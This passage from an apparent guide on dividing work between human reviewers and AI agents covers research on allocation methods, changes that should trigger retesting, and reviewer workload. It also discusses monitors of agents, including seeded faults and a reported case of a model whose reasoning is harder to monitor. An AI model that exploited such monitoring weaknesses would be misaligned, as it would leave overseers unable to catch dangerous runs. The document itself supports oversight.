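Organisations have to test their own allocations partly because there is little evidence about which allocation method works best. In the early 1980s, Price and Pulliam reported on a study their company had done for the US Department of Defense. The department's regulations required designers to allocate functions, but the study found no case in which they had done so systematically across a whole system. Price and Pulliam concluded that no allocation method had yet succeeded system-wide. This doesn't show that the methods fail, because designers had apparently not given any of them a full trial. The finding is also more than 40 years old, and Price and Pulliam were developing their own method.

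A much newer review, by Dickerson and colleagues at the US nuclear regulator, covers work published after 1983. They reported in December 2025 that they had screened 8,729 records and kept 123 sources. About 39% described qualitative methods, which give criteria for different arrangements without measuring them. Another 24% described quantitative methods, often using models or simulations, while 27% mixed the two and 10% did not specify. The quantitative methods were not significantly newer than the qualitative ones.

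Dickerson and colleagues call all three approaches effective and say that the choice depends on the setting. But their percentages measure only how common each approach is, not how well the resulting systems work. The review, which is not peer-reviewed, may also have missed relevant work. The team did not screen the results of any search term that returned more than 1,000 records, although it later found 44 more sources by following references. It also had trouble obtaining technical reports from companies and government agencies, which are likely to contain records of real allocations.

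Price and Pulliam report no direct comparison of role-based with capability-based allocation, and neither do Dickerson and colleagues in their breakdown of methods. Such a study may exist, since neither group set out to find one. The flight-deck simulations are not such a comparison because they tested four existing ways of flying an aircraft, not methods for designing new ones. In a direct comparison, several teams would use each method to design the same system. Researchers would then measure how much harm each design allowed in identical scenarios, including some in which the automation failed.

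### When to reopen the allocation

A test result applies to the people, software and workload tested. At least five kinds of change should prompt the organisation to reconsider the allocation and repeat the relevant tests.

| Change | What may no longer be true | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | Reviewers and monitors recognise the agent's usual errors | Simulation, and seeded faults based on the new model's errors |
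| A new tool | The sorter knows which actions are irreversible | Walk-through, access limits and stop drills |
| Changed volume | Reviewers have enough time | Simulation of busy days |
| Lost staff skill | Reviewers can judge and repair the agents' work themselves | Recorded cases without the software's help, and seeded faults |
| A weaker monitor | The monitor catches most dangerous runs | Seeded faults that have to pass the monitor |

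Even a small change in volume can matter. Each agent creates about 20 minutes of work a day for the reviewers, who have an hour to spare. Three more agents would use up that hour and leave no margin for busy days.

Some systems adjust the allocation automatically. Dickerson and colleagues describe an assembly task in which a robot takes on more of the work when its human partner slows down or makes too many errors, and gives it back when the person improves. Doing the same for the firm's reviewers would be risky, because if software approved more irreversible actions whenever they fell behind, human oversight would be weakest on the busiest days. Switching off some of the agents is a safer way to reduce the reviewers' load.

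A monitor can become less effective even when the monitor itself hasn't changed, particularly if it relies on reading an agent's written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) acknowledged that the model's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than earlier models' reasoning, as the news site Infobae reported in *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana* (2026).

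The firm should name the person who can reopen the allocation, and it should require its AI supplier to announce model changes in advance. Until a new model or tool has passed its tests, the firm can keep using the old one or hold every action by the new one that would affect production systems. The firm also needs a fixed review date, because skill and accuracy can decline gradually, with no single event for anyone to notice.

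Revising one function can change the work in another. Johnson points out that taking a function away from people may save them less work than expected, because they may then have to gather information they used to get while performing it. Suppose the firm stops the reviewers' daily sample reading to save 4.9 hours. If the reviewers then lose their sense of what ordinary runs look like and need one more minute for each of the 200 held actions, that adds back 3.3 hours. The firm should therefore measure the whole job again after each revision, including the parts it didn't mean to change.
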